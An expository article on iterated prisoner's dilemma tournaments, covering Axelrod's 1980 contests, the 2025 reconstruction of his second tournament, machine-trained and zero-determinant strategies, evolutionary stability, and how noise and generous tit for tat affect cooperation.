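# Iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, and how identification and lying change their results

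## The game, the tournament and what the players are assumed to know

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more points in the current round, but two players who both defect earn less than two who both cooperate. Economists, biologists and political scientists use the game to study how cooperation can arise where no authority enforces it. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which he invited people to submit computer programs, set every program against every other, and ranked them by score. A very short program called tit for tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

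A program that copies its partner's last move needs a record of that move and a way to recognize the partner who made it. Axelrod's rules provided both. Outside a tournament, people change their names, hide what they have done and spread stories about each other, so the success of reciprocity under Axelrod's rules does not show how well it would work without them.

### A single round

The prisoner's dilemma is older than the tournaments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name and story. In the story, a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a lighter sentence for confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed. Tournaments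 use points instead of prison terms. The table lists the player's own points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (temptation, 5), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Two cooperators each get R (reward, 3), and two defectors each get P (punishment, 1).

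If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does, and game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. The partner can reason the same way, so both defect and earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

The prisoner's dilemma used in tournaments has payoffs that meet two conditions. The first is that T > R > P > S. If R were larger than T, a player would gain nothing by defecting against a cooperator. If S were larger than P, a player facing a defector would do better to cooperate. If P were larger than R, two defectors would do better than two cooperators, so there would be no dilemma.

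The other condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that steady cooperation earns more than taking turns exploiting each other. Two players who alternated would each earn 5 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. If T were 7, the ordering would still hold, but alternating would average 3.5, and a partner who defected every second round might be keeping to a sensible bargain. The condition therefore makes it safe to treat a defection as a failure to cooperate.

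### Why the last round matters

Unlike in a single round, players in a repeated game can respond to a defection in later rounds. Whether that helps depends on what they know about when the match will end.

If both players know that a match lasts exactly five rounds, the argument for a single round applies to round five, because no rounds follow it, and both defect. In round four, both can foresee this and know that nothing they do will change it, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to rounds three, two and one, so they never cooperate. This is called backward induction, and it applies equally to a match known to last a thousand rounds.

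The argument is valid, but it requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a slight suspicion that the partner might not defect throughout can make frequent cooperation the better choice. It also reports that people behave much the same in long matches of fixed length as in matches of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

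An uncertain end removes the last round from which the induction starts. If the match continues after each round with a fixed probability w, the continuation probability, no round is certain to be the last. A defection that gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) may then lose the player points in many later rounds. If w is high enough, cooperation can earn more points than defection, though two players who always defect still have no reason to change on their own. The match must also have no known maximum length. If both players know that it cannot go beyond round 10,000, for example, they can start the induction there.

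Axelrod announced for his second tournament that each move would have a 0.00346 chance of ending the game, which gives a median length of 200 moves. Under such a rule, a player that reaches round 300 can expect about 288 more rounds, the same number as after round one. But Axelrod actually drew five lengths beforehand and used them for every pair. His report lists only four of them, 63, 77, 151 and 308. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, worked out from the reported average that the fifth must have been 156. The programs did not know the lengths, so they could not use backward induction from a known last round.

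### How a tournament works

Most tournaments are round-robins, in which each program plays a match against every other program. In Axelrod's version, each program also played a copy of itself and a program that chose its moves at random, cooperating half the time. A field of 63 programs has 1,953 pairings between different programs and 63 between copies, or 2,016 in all. The organiser ranks the programs by their average points per match, with no bonus for outscoring a partner.

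A five-round match between tit for tat and a program that always defects shows how the points add up.

| Round | Tit for tat | Constant defection | Points to tit for tat | Points to constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 9 |

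Tit for tat loses its match against constant defection, 4 to 9. But it cooperates throughout against its own copy and earns 15 points, while constant defection earns 5 against its copy. In a tournament with only these two entries, tit for tat therefore finishes first, with 19 points to 14, without winning a match. If matches between copies were left out, constant defection would finish first.

The ranking depends just as much on which other programs enter. The table below shows the same contest after adding a program that always cooperates. Each row gives one program's points from its matches.

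| | Against tit for tat | Against constant defection | Against constant cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 15 | 4 | 15 | 34 |
| Constant defection | 9 | 5 | 25 | 39 |
| Constant cooperation | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

Constant defection now wins, because it takes 25 points from an opponent that never retaliates. In this field it finishes exactly 5 points ahead of tit for tat, however long the matches are. No program is best against every possible field, so a tournament result always depends on the particular set of entrants.

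Winning matches is also a poor guide to rank in larger fields. *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) describes the Axelrod-Python library, a free collection of programs and tournament software. In the paper's tournaments, extortionate strategies, which are built to outscore the partner, won many matches but did not rank particularly high overall. A few programs in the library both won many matches and ranked high.

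### Score, growth and invasion

A tournament score measures how well a strategy does against a fixed list of opponents. In an ecological run, the mix of opponents changes over time. Each entry makes up a share of a large population, and its share in the next generation is its current share times the ratio of its average score to the population's average score, so the shares of strategies that score above average grow and those of strategies below it shrink.

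With the three programs above, this reverses the tournament result. Each program starts at one third of the population, and matches still last five rounds. Constant defection grows at first by exploiting the constant cooperators, reaching about 53 percent of the population in the seventh generation. As the cooperators decline, it meets mostly tit for tat and other constant defectors, and it scores poorly against both. Tit for tat overtakes it in the tenth generation, and by the twentieth, defectors make up less than 3 percent of the population.

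An ecological run can only change the proportions of the strategies it starts with. An invasion test introduces a rare new strategy into a population that plays another, to see whether it spreads. A rare defector among tit-for-tat players earns 9 points a match while the tit-for-tat players earn 15 from each other, so it dies out. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors also fails, earning 4 points a match while the defectors earn 5 from each other. If players meet at random, tit for tat outscores defection only once it makes up more than one seventh of the population.

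A newcomer that always cooperates earns 15 points in a population of tit-for-tat players, the same as everyone else, so selection neither favours nor removes it. Its numbers may drift upwards by chance, and defectors can then exploit it. Every strategy in the repeated game has neutral mutants like this, which behave exactly as the natives do until some third strategy arrives. The strictest definition of evolutionary stability, proposed by the biologist John Maynard Smith, requires the natives to do better than any newcomer, either against the natives or, if the two tie there, against the newcomer. No strategy in the repeated game can meet it. Axelrod called tit for tat evolutionarily stable and later authors proved that no strategy is, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they used different definitions, so the claims do not conflict.

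Chance matters more when the population is small. Each step of a Moran process copies one member of a fixed-size population, chosen with probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaces a member chosen at random. Without mutation, one strategy eventually fills the whole population. A strategy's fixation probability is the probability that it will be the one to do so.

In a population of ten, a single player whose strategy has no advantage has a fixation probability of 10 percent. With the five-round scores, the standard formula gives 10.1 percent for a lone tit-for-tat player among nine defectors and 2.6 percent for a lone defector among nine tit-for-tat players. A lone tit-for-tat player, which could not get started in a large population, therefore does about as well in a small one as a player with no advantage, because a lucky early copy gives it a partner to cooperate with.

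In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) estimated fixation probabilities for all pairs of 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14. The best invaders were strategies trained to maximize their score. The strategies that best resisted invasion used their opening moves to distinguish copies of themselves from other strategies.

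### What the standard rules take for granted

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) assumes that a player recognises its partner and remembers their interactions so far. The surviving code of his second tournament shows that a program had to do little to meet this assumption. The tournament software kept the matches apart, so a program could assume that all the moves in a match came from one partner. At each turn, the program received the partner's last move, its own last move, the turn number, the two running scores and a random number, but no name for the partner.

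A bug in Champion, one of the high-ranking entries, could break the separation between matches. Its code never reset a counter to zero, so a value from one match could carry over into the next, and the program's choices against a new partner could depend partly on an earlier partner's record. Knight and colleagues found the bug while reconstructing the tournament, but could not tell whether it had affected Axelrod's published results.

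The rules also give each program its partner's actual last move, without error. The running scores would also reveal that move, because all four payoffs differ. For example, if a player cooperates and earns nothing, its partner must have defected. A study of lying about the last move therefore has to hide the scores as well as the move.

Players cannot send each other messages. The six inputs cannot carry a promise, an excuse or a warning about another player. Axelrod also excludes enforceable threats and commitments, and any way to be sure what the other player is about to do, so a program cannot read its partner's code. Later software allows this, and the Axelrod-Python library labels each strategy by whether it inspects its partner's source code.

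Each entrant submits one program, so a program has no teammates apart from its own copy. Its author has no reason to design it to lose so that another program can win.

### Identification and lying

Identification is any means by which an agent learns whom it faces. An agent may recognise an individual it has met before and remember how that individual played. It may recognise a member of its own team, even one it has never met, which in a tournament is done through an opening code, a pre-arranged sequence of first moves. Or it may be able to read the other agent's program, which can allow it to predict what that agent will do next.

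A report is a statement about a past move, and lying is deliberately giving a false report. Unlike noise, which is accidental error in carrying out or perceiving a move, a lie can be timed to benefit the liar.

An agent can lie about its own conduct, as when a flatmate says he has paid the gas bill but has not. If the others believe him, he keeps the money and avoids retaliation. An agent can also lie about someone else, as when a builder tells a homeowner that a rival abandoned his last job, although the rival finished it. This second kind of lie has an effect only if players act on what third parties tell them, and they then punish someone who did nothing wrong.

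## What the tournaments found, from Axelrod to the 2025 reconstruction

### Two tournaments and an ecological run

Axelrod's *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) presented his first tournament as a primer on how to play the game well. He recruited mainly game theory experts from economics, psychology, sociology, political science and mathematics. They sent in 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that chose its moves at random. Every match lasted 200 rounds, so two constant cooperators would have earned 600 points each and two constant defectors 200. One of the intricate entries, Axelrod later recalled, built a statistical model of its partner during the match and used it to pick each move. Tit for tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest program and won with an average of 504 points a match.

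Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect. Eight of the fifteen programs were nice, and they took the first eight places. The lowest-scoring nice program averaged 472 points, and the highest-scoring of the others averaged 401. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores (its first author is Amnon Rapoport, not the man who entered tit for tat). The table shows that the nice programs did well because they earned between 594 and 602 points in every match with one another.

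Since the nice programs did equally well against each other, their order depended on their scores against the other seven, especially Downing and Graaskamp, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Tit for tat scored 597 points against each of these two. The runner-up scored 601 against Downing but only 310 against Graaskamp, and finished 4 points a match behind tit for tat. If both kingmakers are removed from the table and the remaining scores are added up, tit for tat drops to eighth out of thirteen, behind every other nice program.

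For the second tournament, Axelrod sent entrants a detailed analysis of the first. He received 62 programs from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists, and the random program brought the total to 63. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) emphasised that entrants could design their programs around the lessons of the first round. Several tried to improve on tit for tat. Rapoport resubmitted tit for tat unchanged, and it won again. The second win looked like much stronger evidence for tit for tat than the first, because everyone had known which program to beat.

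Axelrod then put the second tournament's programs through an ecological run, which Tesfatsion (2003) lists as a third contest in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*. Constant defection faded in the earlier three-program example once its victims were gone, and in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mathieu and Delahaye (2017) found the same among the 32 simplest strategies. Tit for tat does not depend on such victims. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) write that people came to regard it as the most robust basic strategy because it won both tournaments and also succeeded in Axelrod's evolutionary experiments.

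The starting field still affects the outcome of an ecological run. Once only nice programs are left, they all earn about 3 points a round and selection nearly stops, so the final shares mostly reflect how well each program did while the other programs were dying out.

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It was nice, which kept it out of needless conflict. It retaliated at once, which discouraged partners from defecting again. It was forgiving, so it cooperated again once its partner did. It was also clear, so a partner could work out what it was doing and see that cooperating was the way to do well against it. He therefore advised players not to be envious, meaning not to try to outscore their partner, not to defect first, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever.

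Rapoport and colleagues doubt that the first tournament supports such general advice. They point out that most competitions count wins, and that tit for tat would come last by that measure because it can never outscore a partner. This objection is weak, since Axelrod had told entrants to maximise points. They also tested a different format while still scoring by points. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, held a round-robin in each group, and sent the three winners to a final. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42 percent of cases, but won only 11 percent of the tournaments. The original runner-up won 30 percent and the program that had come sixth won 25 percent. The kingmakers had usually been eliminated before the final, so tit for tat lost its advantage over the other nice programs.

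### Running the second tournament again

Nobody can rerun the first tournament, because only the published report survives. For the second, the University of Michigan kept the programs on a web page, in a single Fortran file last updated in 1996, but the final code of the tournament itself is lost. Knight and colleagues removed the web formatting, made the small changes a modern compiler needed, and wrote an interface that lets the Axelrod-Python library call each original program at every turn. Earlier researchers had often had to rewrite the strategies from descriptions, but several entries have no description apart from the code.

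Some of the programs make random choices, and Axelrod's random numbers are lost too. The team therefore ran the tournament 25,000 times, always with the same five match lengths. The table shows some of the leading programs. Names such as k42r are labels from the Fortran file.

| Program | Author | Rank in 1980 | Rank in the reconstruction | Points per round | Rate of cooperation | Runs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
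| Tit for tat | Anatol Rapoport | 1 | 1 | 2.878 | 92% | 63% |
| k42r | Otto Borufsen | 3 | 2 | 2.861 | 92% | 31% |
| k44r | William Adams | 5 | 3 | 2.826 | 88% | 0.4% |
| k49r | Rob Cave | 4 | 4 | 2.826 | 89% | 0 |
| k75r | Paul Harrington | 8 | 5 | 2.826 | 80% | 2% |
| Champion | Danny Champion | 2 | 12 | 2.791 | 95% | 0 |

The reconstruction's ranking was close to the 1980 one. Forty of the 63 programs changed places, but usually by no more than three, and the same program came last. Tit for tat was the most likely winner, but the result depended on the random numbers used, and another program, usually Borufsen's, won in more than a third of the runs.

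Borufsen's k42r is an elaborated tit for tat. It normally copies its partner, but it has routines for escaping mutual defection and cycles of alternating punishment. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the partner has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the partner seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting. These additions gained it little against the 1980 entrants but helped more against other sets of opponents.

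The biggest surprise was Champion, which fell from second to twelfth. It cooperates for ten rounds and copies its partner for the next fifteen. After that, it defects only if the partner has just defected, the partner has cooperated in less than 60 percent of rounds so far, and a random draw goes against the partner. The code failed to reset the count of the partner's cooperative moves between matches. This would make a new partner look more cooperative than it was, so Champion would let more defections pass. Knight and colleagues fixed the counter before running the tournament.

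The bug may therefore explain Champion's second place in 1980, unless Axelrod ran each match as a separate job, which would have prevented the error. He may also have used a version of the program that has not survived. Chance is less likely, since the repaired Champion outscored the programs now ranked second or third in only one of 25,000 runs. The ten-place difference is small in points, because only 0.035 points a round separate third place from twelfth.

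Axelrod also found that he could predict a program's average score quite accurately from its results against just five of the 63 programs. When Knight and colleagues fitted the same model to their own data, those five results accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 98 percent in Axelrod's report. Results against the two kingmakers had similarly separated the nice programs in the first tournament.

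### Why so cooperative a field suited tit for tat

The programs cooperated 75 percent of the time on average across the reconstructed tournaments. Only those in the bottom 14 percent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time, and the leading programs almost always cooperated with one another. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the briefing, from which entrants knew that tit for tat had won, so many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated with it.

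Two players together can earn at most 6 points in a round, 3 each. Tit for tat never finishes a match ahead of its partner, so it can never average more than 3 points a round. A program that exploits a partner that keeps cooperating can average up to 5. Tit for tat can therefore win a tournament only if most partners let it score close to 3 and few let other programs score much more than 3. In the reconstructed tournament it averaged 2.878, 96 percent of its maximum.

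### Changing the entrants

The Axelrod-Python library holds 209 strategies that were not in the 1980 tournament. Knight and colleagues simulated the matches between all 272 strategies, including the original 63, and used the results to work out which strategy would have won if any one, two, three or four of the 209 had been added to the original tournament. That gave them nearly 79 million enlarged tournaments.

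| Newcomers added | Fields won by tit for tat | Fields won by k42r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

The 63 and 85 percent figures measure different things, so they do not show that a newcomer raises tit for tat's chances. The 63 percent is a share of repeated runs of one field, and luck varies from run to run. The 85 percent is a share of different fields, each counted once with its 250 repetitions averaged together, so luck plays a much smaller part. The table does show that a few newcomers can rarely change the result. No newcomer won when added alone, and when four were added, an original entrant still won 98 percent of the time. The paper does not explain why tit for tat's share falls and then recovers. Even with four newcomers, 94 percent of the field is still from 1980, so the results are little guide to how tit for tat would do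 against mostly new strategies.

The results changed slightly more when Knight and colleagues added programs from a small tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin held in 2012. That tournament centered on zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson had just discovered and which can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' scores. Extortionate versions use this to secure the larger share of any gain, while generous versions accept the smaller share. With these programs added to Axelrod's, cooperation stayed high, at about 73 percent. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first, followed by k42r, generous tit for tat (which sometimes cooperates after a defection), and tit for tat. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

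Noise changed the results much more, even without new entrants. The team gave each move of the original programs a 1 percent chance of flipping to its opposite. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and several programs from the middle of the ranking rose to the top. Tit for tat, which answers an accidental defection as if it were deliberate, lost its lead and finished behind k42r, which came tenth. The new winner cooperated 61 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for tit for tat. The team concedes that the comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have written more forgiving programs if Axelrod had announced noise in the rules.

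In the full field of 272 programs, without noise, the best of the 1980 leaders, k42r, came sixteenth. Of the fifteen programs above it, eleven were produced by machine training and four were designed by people. The cooperation rate across the field was 63 percent. The winners cooperated with one another but took advantage of weaker programs, which tit for tat cannot do. Some of the old entries ranked higher when noise was added to this large field. The best of them came fifth with 1 percent noise and third with 5 percent. Features that hadn't helped in the friendly field of 1980 were useful in this less predictable one.

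### Strategies trained by machine

Most of the new leaders come from *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017). The team started with several kinds of adjustable program, including lookup tables, small neural networks and machines that switch between a few internal states. They then used search algorithms to adjust each program's settings to raise its total score against the strategies in the library.

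The most successful program was a lookup table. It stores one response, cooperate or defect, for each of the 64 possible combinations of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the table's own last two moves. The rules forbade programs to identify an opponent by name, but the table uses the opponent's first two moves throughout the match, and these give it a clue to the kind of program it faces.

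Harper and colleagues entered the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 programs, with 200 rounds per match, and ran it 50,000 times. The top eleven were all trained strategies. The lookup table averaged 2.955 points a round and never finished below eighth. Tit for tat never won the tournament, but the best programs, like it, did not defect first, cooperated with other strong programs and retaliated quickly. They also won few matches outright; the lookup table won about 48 out of 175.

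The programs had trained against many of the opponents they later met in the tournament, so this result may overstate how well they play against unfamiliar ones. A better test would enter them in tournaments with varying numbers and mixes of opponents.

### Axelrod's advice after 45,600 tournaments

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran something close to that test. They drew about 11,400 random selections of 3 to 195 strategies from the library. Each selection played four tournaments: one with matches of fixed length, one with noise, one with a random end to each match, and one with both noise and a random end. The main analysis excludes tournaments in which the chance of an error or of the match ending was above 10 percent.

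Trained strategies again did well, taking ten of the top fifteen places in the standard tournaments. But no strategy did well in every type of tournament. DBS, a strategy designed to tell accidental moves from intended ones, typically came first under noise but did not make the top fifteen where matches ended at random. Tit for tat did respectably, but in the earlier version of the analysis, Glynatsi and Knight found that about a third of the field finished above it in a typical standard tournament.

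From the habits of the winners, Glynatsi and colleagues drew five recommendations, which revise Axelrod's four and add one.

| Axelrod | Glynatsi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Do not be envious | Be a little envious |
| Do not defect first | Do not defect first if there is no noise or matches are long |
| Reciprocate cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short matches, and be generous under noise |
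| Do not be too clever | Cleverness is fine |
| | Adapt to the field, especially to its average rate of cooperation |

The case for cleverness is the easiest to accept, because many elaborate programs rank high. Axelrod's warning against it made sense in fields where complicated entries mostly hurt their own scores, but training against a large set of opponents seems to avoid this problem. As for envy, the winners played somewhat like extortionate strategies but didn't go as far. Extortionate strategies try to exploit everyone, including strong partners, and cannot get back to mutual cooperation afterwards, so a successful program has to be selective about which opponents it exploits.

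In the standard tournaments, programs that cooperated more often after a partner had exploited them tended to finish lower. On a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last, the fitted model placed programs that always did so about 0.3 closer to last place than programs that never did, with its other features held constant. Yet many winners cooperated about half the time after being exploited, so some forgiveness is evidently compatible with winning. These findings are correlations across one library of strategies, and the model accounts for just over half of the variation in rank.

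The advice to match the field's average rate of cooperation is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that matching the average may explain tit for tat's early success, because a program that copies its partners should end up cooperating about as often as they do. But in the reconstruction of the tournament it won, tit for tat cooperated 92 percent of the time in a field that averaged 75, because its partners cooperated with it more than with other programs. The winner of the 272-program tournament also cooperated well above its field's average, at 76 percent compared with 63. The advice seems too simple as a general rule, since it closely fits only the noisy rerun of Axelrod's field, where the winner cooperated slightly less than average.

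### Fields that nobody picked by hand

All these tournaments used strategies that someone had chosen to write or train. Mathieu and Delahaye instead entered every possible strategy of a given kind. What they call a complete class contains all deterministic strategies that use a player's own last X moves and the partner's last Y moves. With one move of each, there are 32 strategies, since each must specify an opening move and a response to each of four situations. With one of the player's own moves and two of the partner's, there are 1,024. With two of each, there are 262,144, too many to run, so they took random samples for longer memories. Their largest fields had about 6,000 strategies, and matches lasted 1,000 rounds. They ranked strategies mainly by how well they survived in evolutionary competition.

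Tit for tat again did well for such a short rule, but it did not win. When Mathieu and Delahaye added it to the class of 1,024, it came thirteenth. When they instead added a slightly harsher variant, which plays tit for tat until the partner defects twice in a row and then always defects, it came first. In a field of 5,021 programs, this variant and two others of similar severity took the first three places. Tit for tat is seventh in the final list of recommended strategies. Mathieu and Delahaye conclude that tit for tat is not severe enough, while a program that never forgives a single defection is too severe.

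That is nearly the opposite of the lesson from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, where the generous strategies finished ahead of tit for tat. Much of the difference probably comes from which strategies were entered. A complete class includes every rule, even the senseless ones, and exactly half of its members open by defecting. Forgiving such partners often gains nothing. Most of the strategies in Axelrod's tournaments were designed to cooperate, so forgiving them was more likely to raise a strategy's score.

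Mathieu and Delahaye found their results stable in other respects. The same ten strategies stayed on top whenever matches lasted more than ten rounds, and the order of those ten stopped changing at about sixty rounds. Changing the payoffs from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 2, 1, 0 and 0 also made little difference. This is only a mild test, because the new payoffs are a borderline case of the dilemma. A player facing a defector scores nothing whatever it does, and players who take turns exploiting each other score as much as players who cooperate. Rapoport and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

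Even the strategies that came out of the complete classes did not keep their rank in other tournaments. One of them, Winner12, finished third in the field of 5,021 and, with the same code, about thirteenth in the tournament of Harper and colleagues, behind the trained programs. A strategy's rank depends as much on the other entrants as on the strategy itself, and this applies to tit for tat's two victories too. Some habits carry over better than any single program does. In the large fields without noise, the leaders usually opened by cooperating, kept cooperating with partners who did the same, and responded quickly to defection.

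## Why reciprocity holds, and what accidental errors do to it

The leading programs in those tournaments responded quickly to defection. A quick response deters a partner only if the match is likely to last long enough for the partner to lose more from the response than it gained by defecting. For tit for tat, the payoffs determine how long that is.

### How long a match has to be

Suppose that everyone in a population plays tit for tat and that each match continues after every round with probability w. Two such players earn R in the first round, R again with probability w, R a third time with probability w², and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A newcomer that always defects earns T in the first round and P in every later one, for an expected total of T + wP/(1 − w). It does no better than the natives if

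R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w),

which rearranges to w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, w must be at least 1/2.

A newcomer that alternates between defecting and cooperating is harder to deter. Each time it cooperates, tit for tat cooperates in the following round, and the newcomer can then defect against it again. It earns T, S, T, S and so on, for an expected total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). This is no more than the R/(1 − w) that tit-for-tat players expect from each other when w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. At w = 0.6, tit-for-tat players expect 7.5 points from each other, while a constant defector expects 6.5 against them and an alternator expects 7.8, so the population resists only the constant defector.

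If neither constant defection nor alternating between defection and cooperation does better against tit for tat than steady cooperation, no other strategy does. Tit for tat's next move depends only on its partner's last move, so the partner can do no better than to make the same choice each time it faces one of two situations. When tit for tat is about to cooperate, the partner can cooperate and keep cooperating, or it can defect. When tit for tat is about to retaliate, the partner can keep defecting, which produces constant defection, or cooperate once and start again, which produces alternation.

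These conditions are easy to meet. A match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so the two thresholds correspond to average lengths of two and three rounds. The rule Axelrod announced for his second tournament implies a w of about 0.997.

### Why passing both tests is not enough

The two tests show only that no newcomer can earn more than the natives. Unconditional cooperators earn the same as the natives, so they can still spread by chance, and defectors can then invade. If unconditional cooperators make up a share x of the population and the rest play tit for tat, a rare defector earns more than either once x exceeds 1 − 1/(2w). This threshold is 44 percent at w = 0.9 and approaches one half as w approaches 1.

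The problem extends beyond tit for tat. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that when w is high, no pure strategy (one that never chooses its moves at random) can be evolutionarily stable. They wrote that this casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* recounts how researchers proved, over a series of papers, that no stable strategy exists when players maintain long-term relationships.

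Tit for two tats can enter a tit for tat population as a neutral newcomer and then spread. It retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it always cooperates with tit for tat and earns the same score. Their scores can differ once mutation introduces a few players of suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. Tit for tat answers the opening defection, and the two then take turns defecting, for an average of 2.5 points a round. Tit for two tats keeps cooperating after the opening defection and earns 3 points in every later round. If w is above 2/3, tit for two tats scores higher against suspicious tit for tat, so it can gradually replace tit for tat for as long as mutation keeps supplying suspicious players.

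Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak salvaged part of Axelrod's claim by asking the weaker question of how large a group of invaders a strategy can survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they proved that no strategy can survive every invasion by a group as large as its own population. As w approaches 1, strategies that are never first to defect and always retaliate at once come as close to that limit as any strategy can. Tit for tat has this advantage, but so do many other strategies. It doesn't protect them against a long series of small invasions, each of which can slightly reduce the number of natives. The proof also covers only players that never make mistakes.

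### Two kinds of error

A player that intends to cooperate may defect by accident, and one that intends to defect may cooperate. Au and Nau (2006) call this mis-implementation in *Accident or Intention*. The accidental move still counts and determines both players' scores. In a misperception, the player makes the intended move and both players are scored on it, but the partner mistakes it for the opposite move.

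After an error of execution, both players have the same record, even if only one of them knows the move was an accident. After an error of perception, their records differ, and neither player has any reason to think its own is wrong. A deliberate false report can create the same disagreement, except that the liar knows about it. Perception can fail even when players observe only their own points. In a model by Bendor, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, the sucker's payoff rises or falls by a random amount, so players who infer their partner's move from their own score sometimes get it wrong.

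Both kinds of error have much the same effect on two tit-for-tat players. In the match below, player A defects by accident in round 2, and neither player makes another mistake.

| Round | Player A | Player B | Points to A | Points to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by accident | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
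| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B copies A's accidental defection from round 2, while A copies B's cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round. If A had cooperated in round 2 but B had mistaken it for defection, the same cycle would have started one round later.

Only another error can end the cycle. In round 6, A is due to defect and B to cooperate. If A cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperating. If B defects by mistake, both keep defecting until one of them makes another error, which restarts the alternation. In a long match, the players therefore spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation. They average a quarter of R + P + S + T, or 2.25 points, the same as if both had tossed coins.

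The average tends to 2.25 at any error rate above zero and below one half, but the players take longer to get there when the rate is lower. With a 1 percent chance of error on each move, a 200-round match contains about four errors, so much of it may pass before the damage builds up. Au and Nau report that tit for tat still came first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance of misperception, and this may be part of the reason. It came sixth in a similar tournament by Christian Donninger, which had 21 strategies and a 10 percent chance of error. Tit for two tats and two versions of Downing, one of the kingmakers of 1980, finished ahead of it.

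The arithmetic for the alternator also applies to B's choice after A's accidental defection. B can retaliate and earn T, S, T, S and so on, or cooperate and earn R in every round. Cooperating earns more whenever w is above 2/3, the same condition under which tit for tat resists an alternator. Tit for tat therefore deters deliberate defection with a response that harms the player who carries it out. Without accidents, tit-for-tat players never have to retaliate against each other.

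### Generous tit for tat

The oldest repair is to forgive some defections at random. Generous tit for tat cooperates whenever its partner has just cooperated, and after a defection it cooperates with probability g. A higher g ends cycles of punishment sooner, but it also means that deliberate defection is punished less often.

In a long match, a partner that defects once against a generous player gains T − R, or 2 points, in that round. The generous player retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − g, and if it does, a partner that has returned to cooperating loses R − S, or 3 points. A single defection therefore brings no net gain on average as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, which means g can be at most 1/3.

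Constant defection sets a looser limit. A constant defector meets cooperation with probability g and retaliation otherwise, so it averages 5g + (1 − g), or 1 + 4g, which is at most 3 when g is at most 1/2. The safe rate of forgiveness is the smaller of the two limits, 1/3. Per Molander derived the general formula in 1985: the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). The Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces it but gives 25 percent for these payoffs, although the formula gives 1/3.

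At this rate, an accidental defection between two generous players leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. The pair loses 1 point in each round in which only one of them defects, so they lose about 3 points per accident. As errors become rarer, their average score approaches 3.

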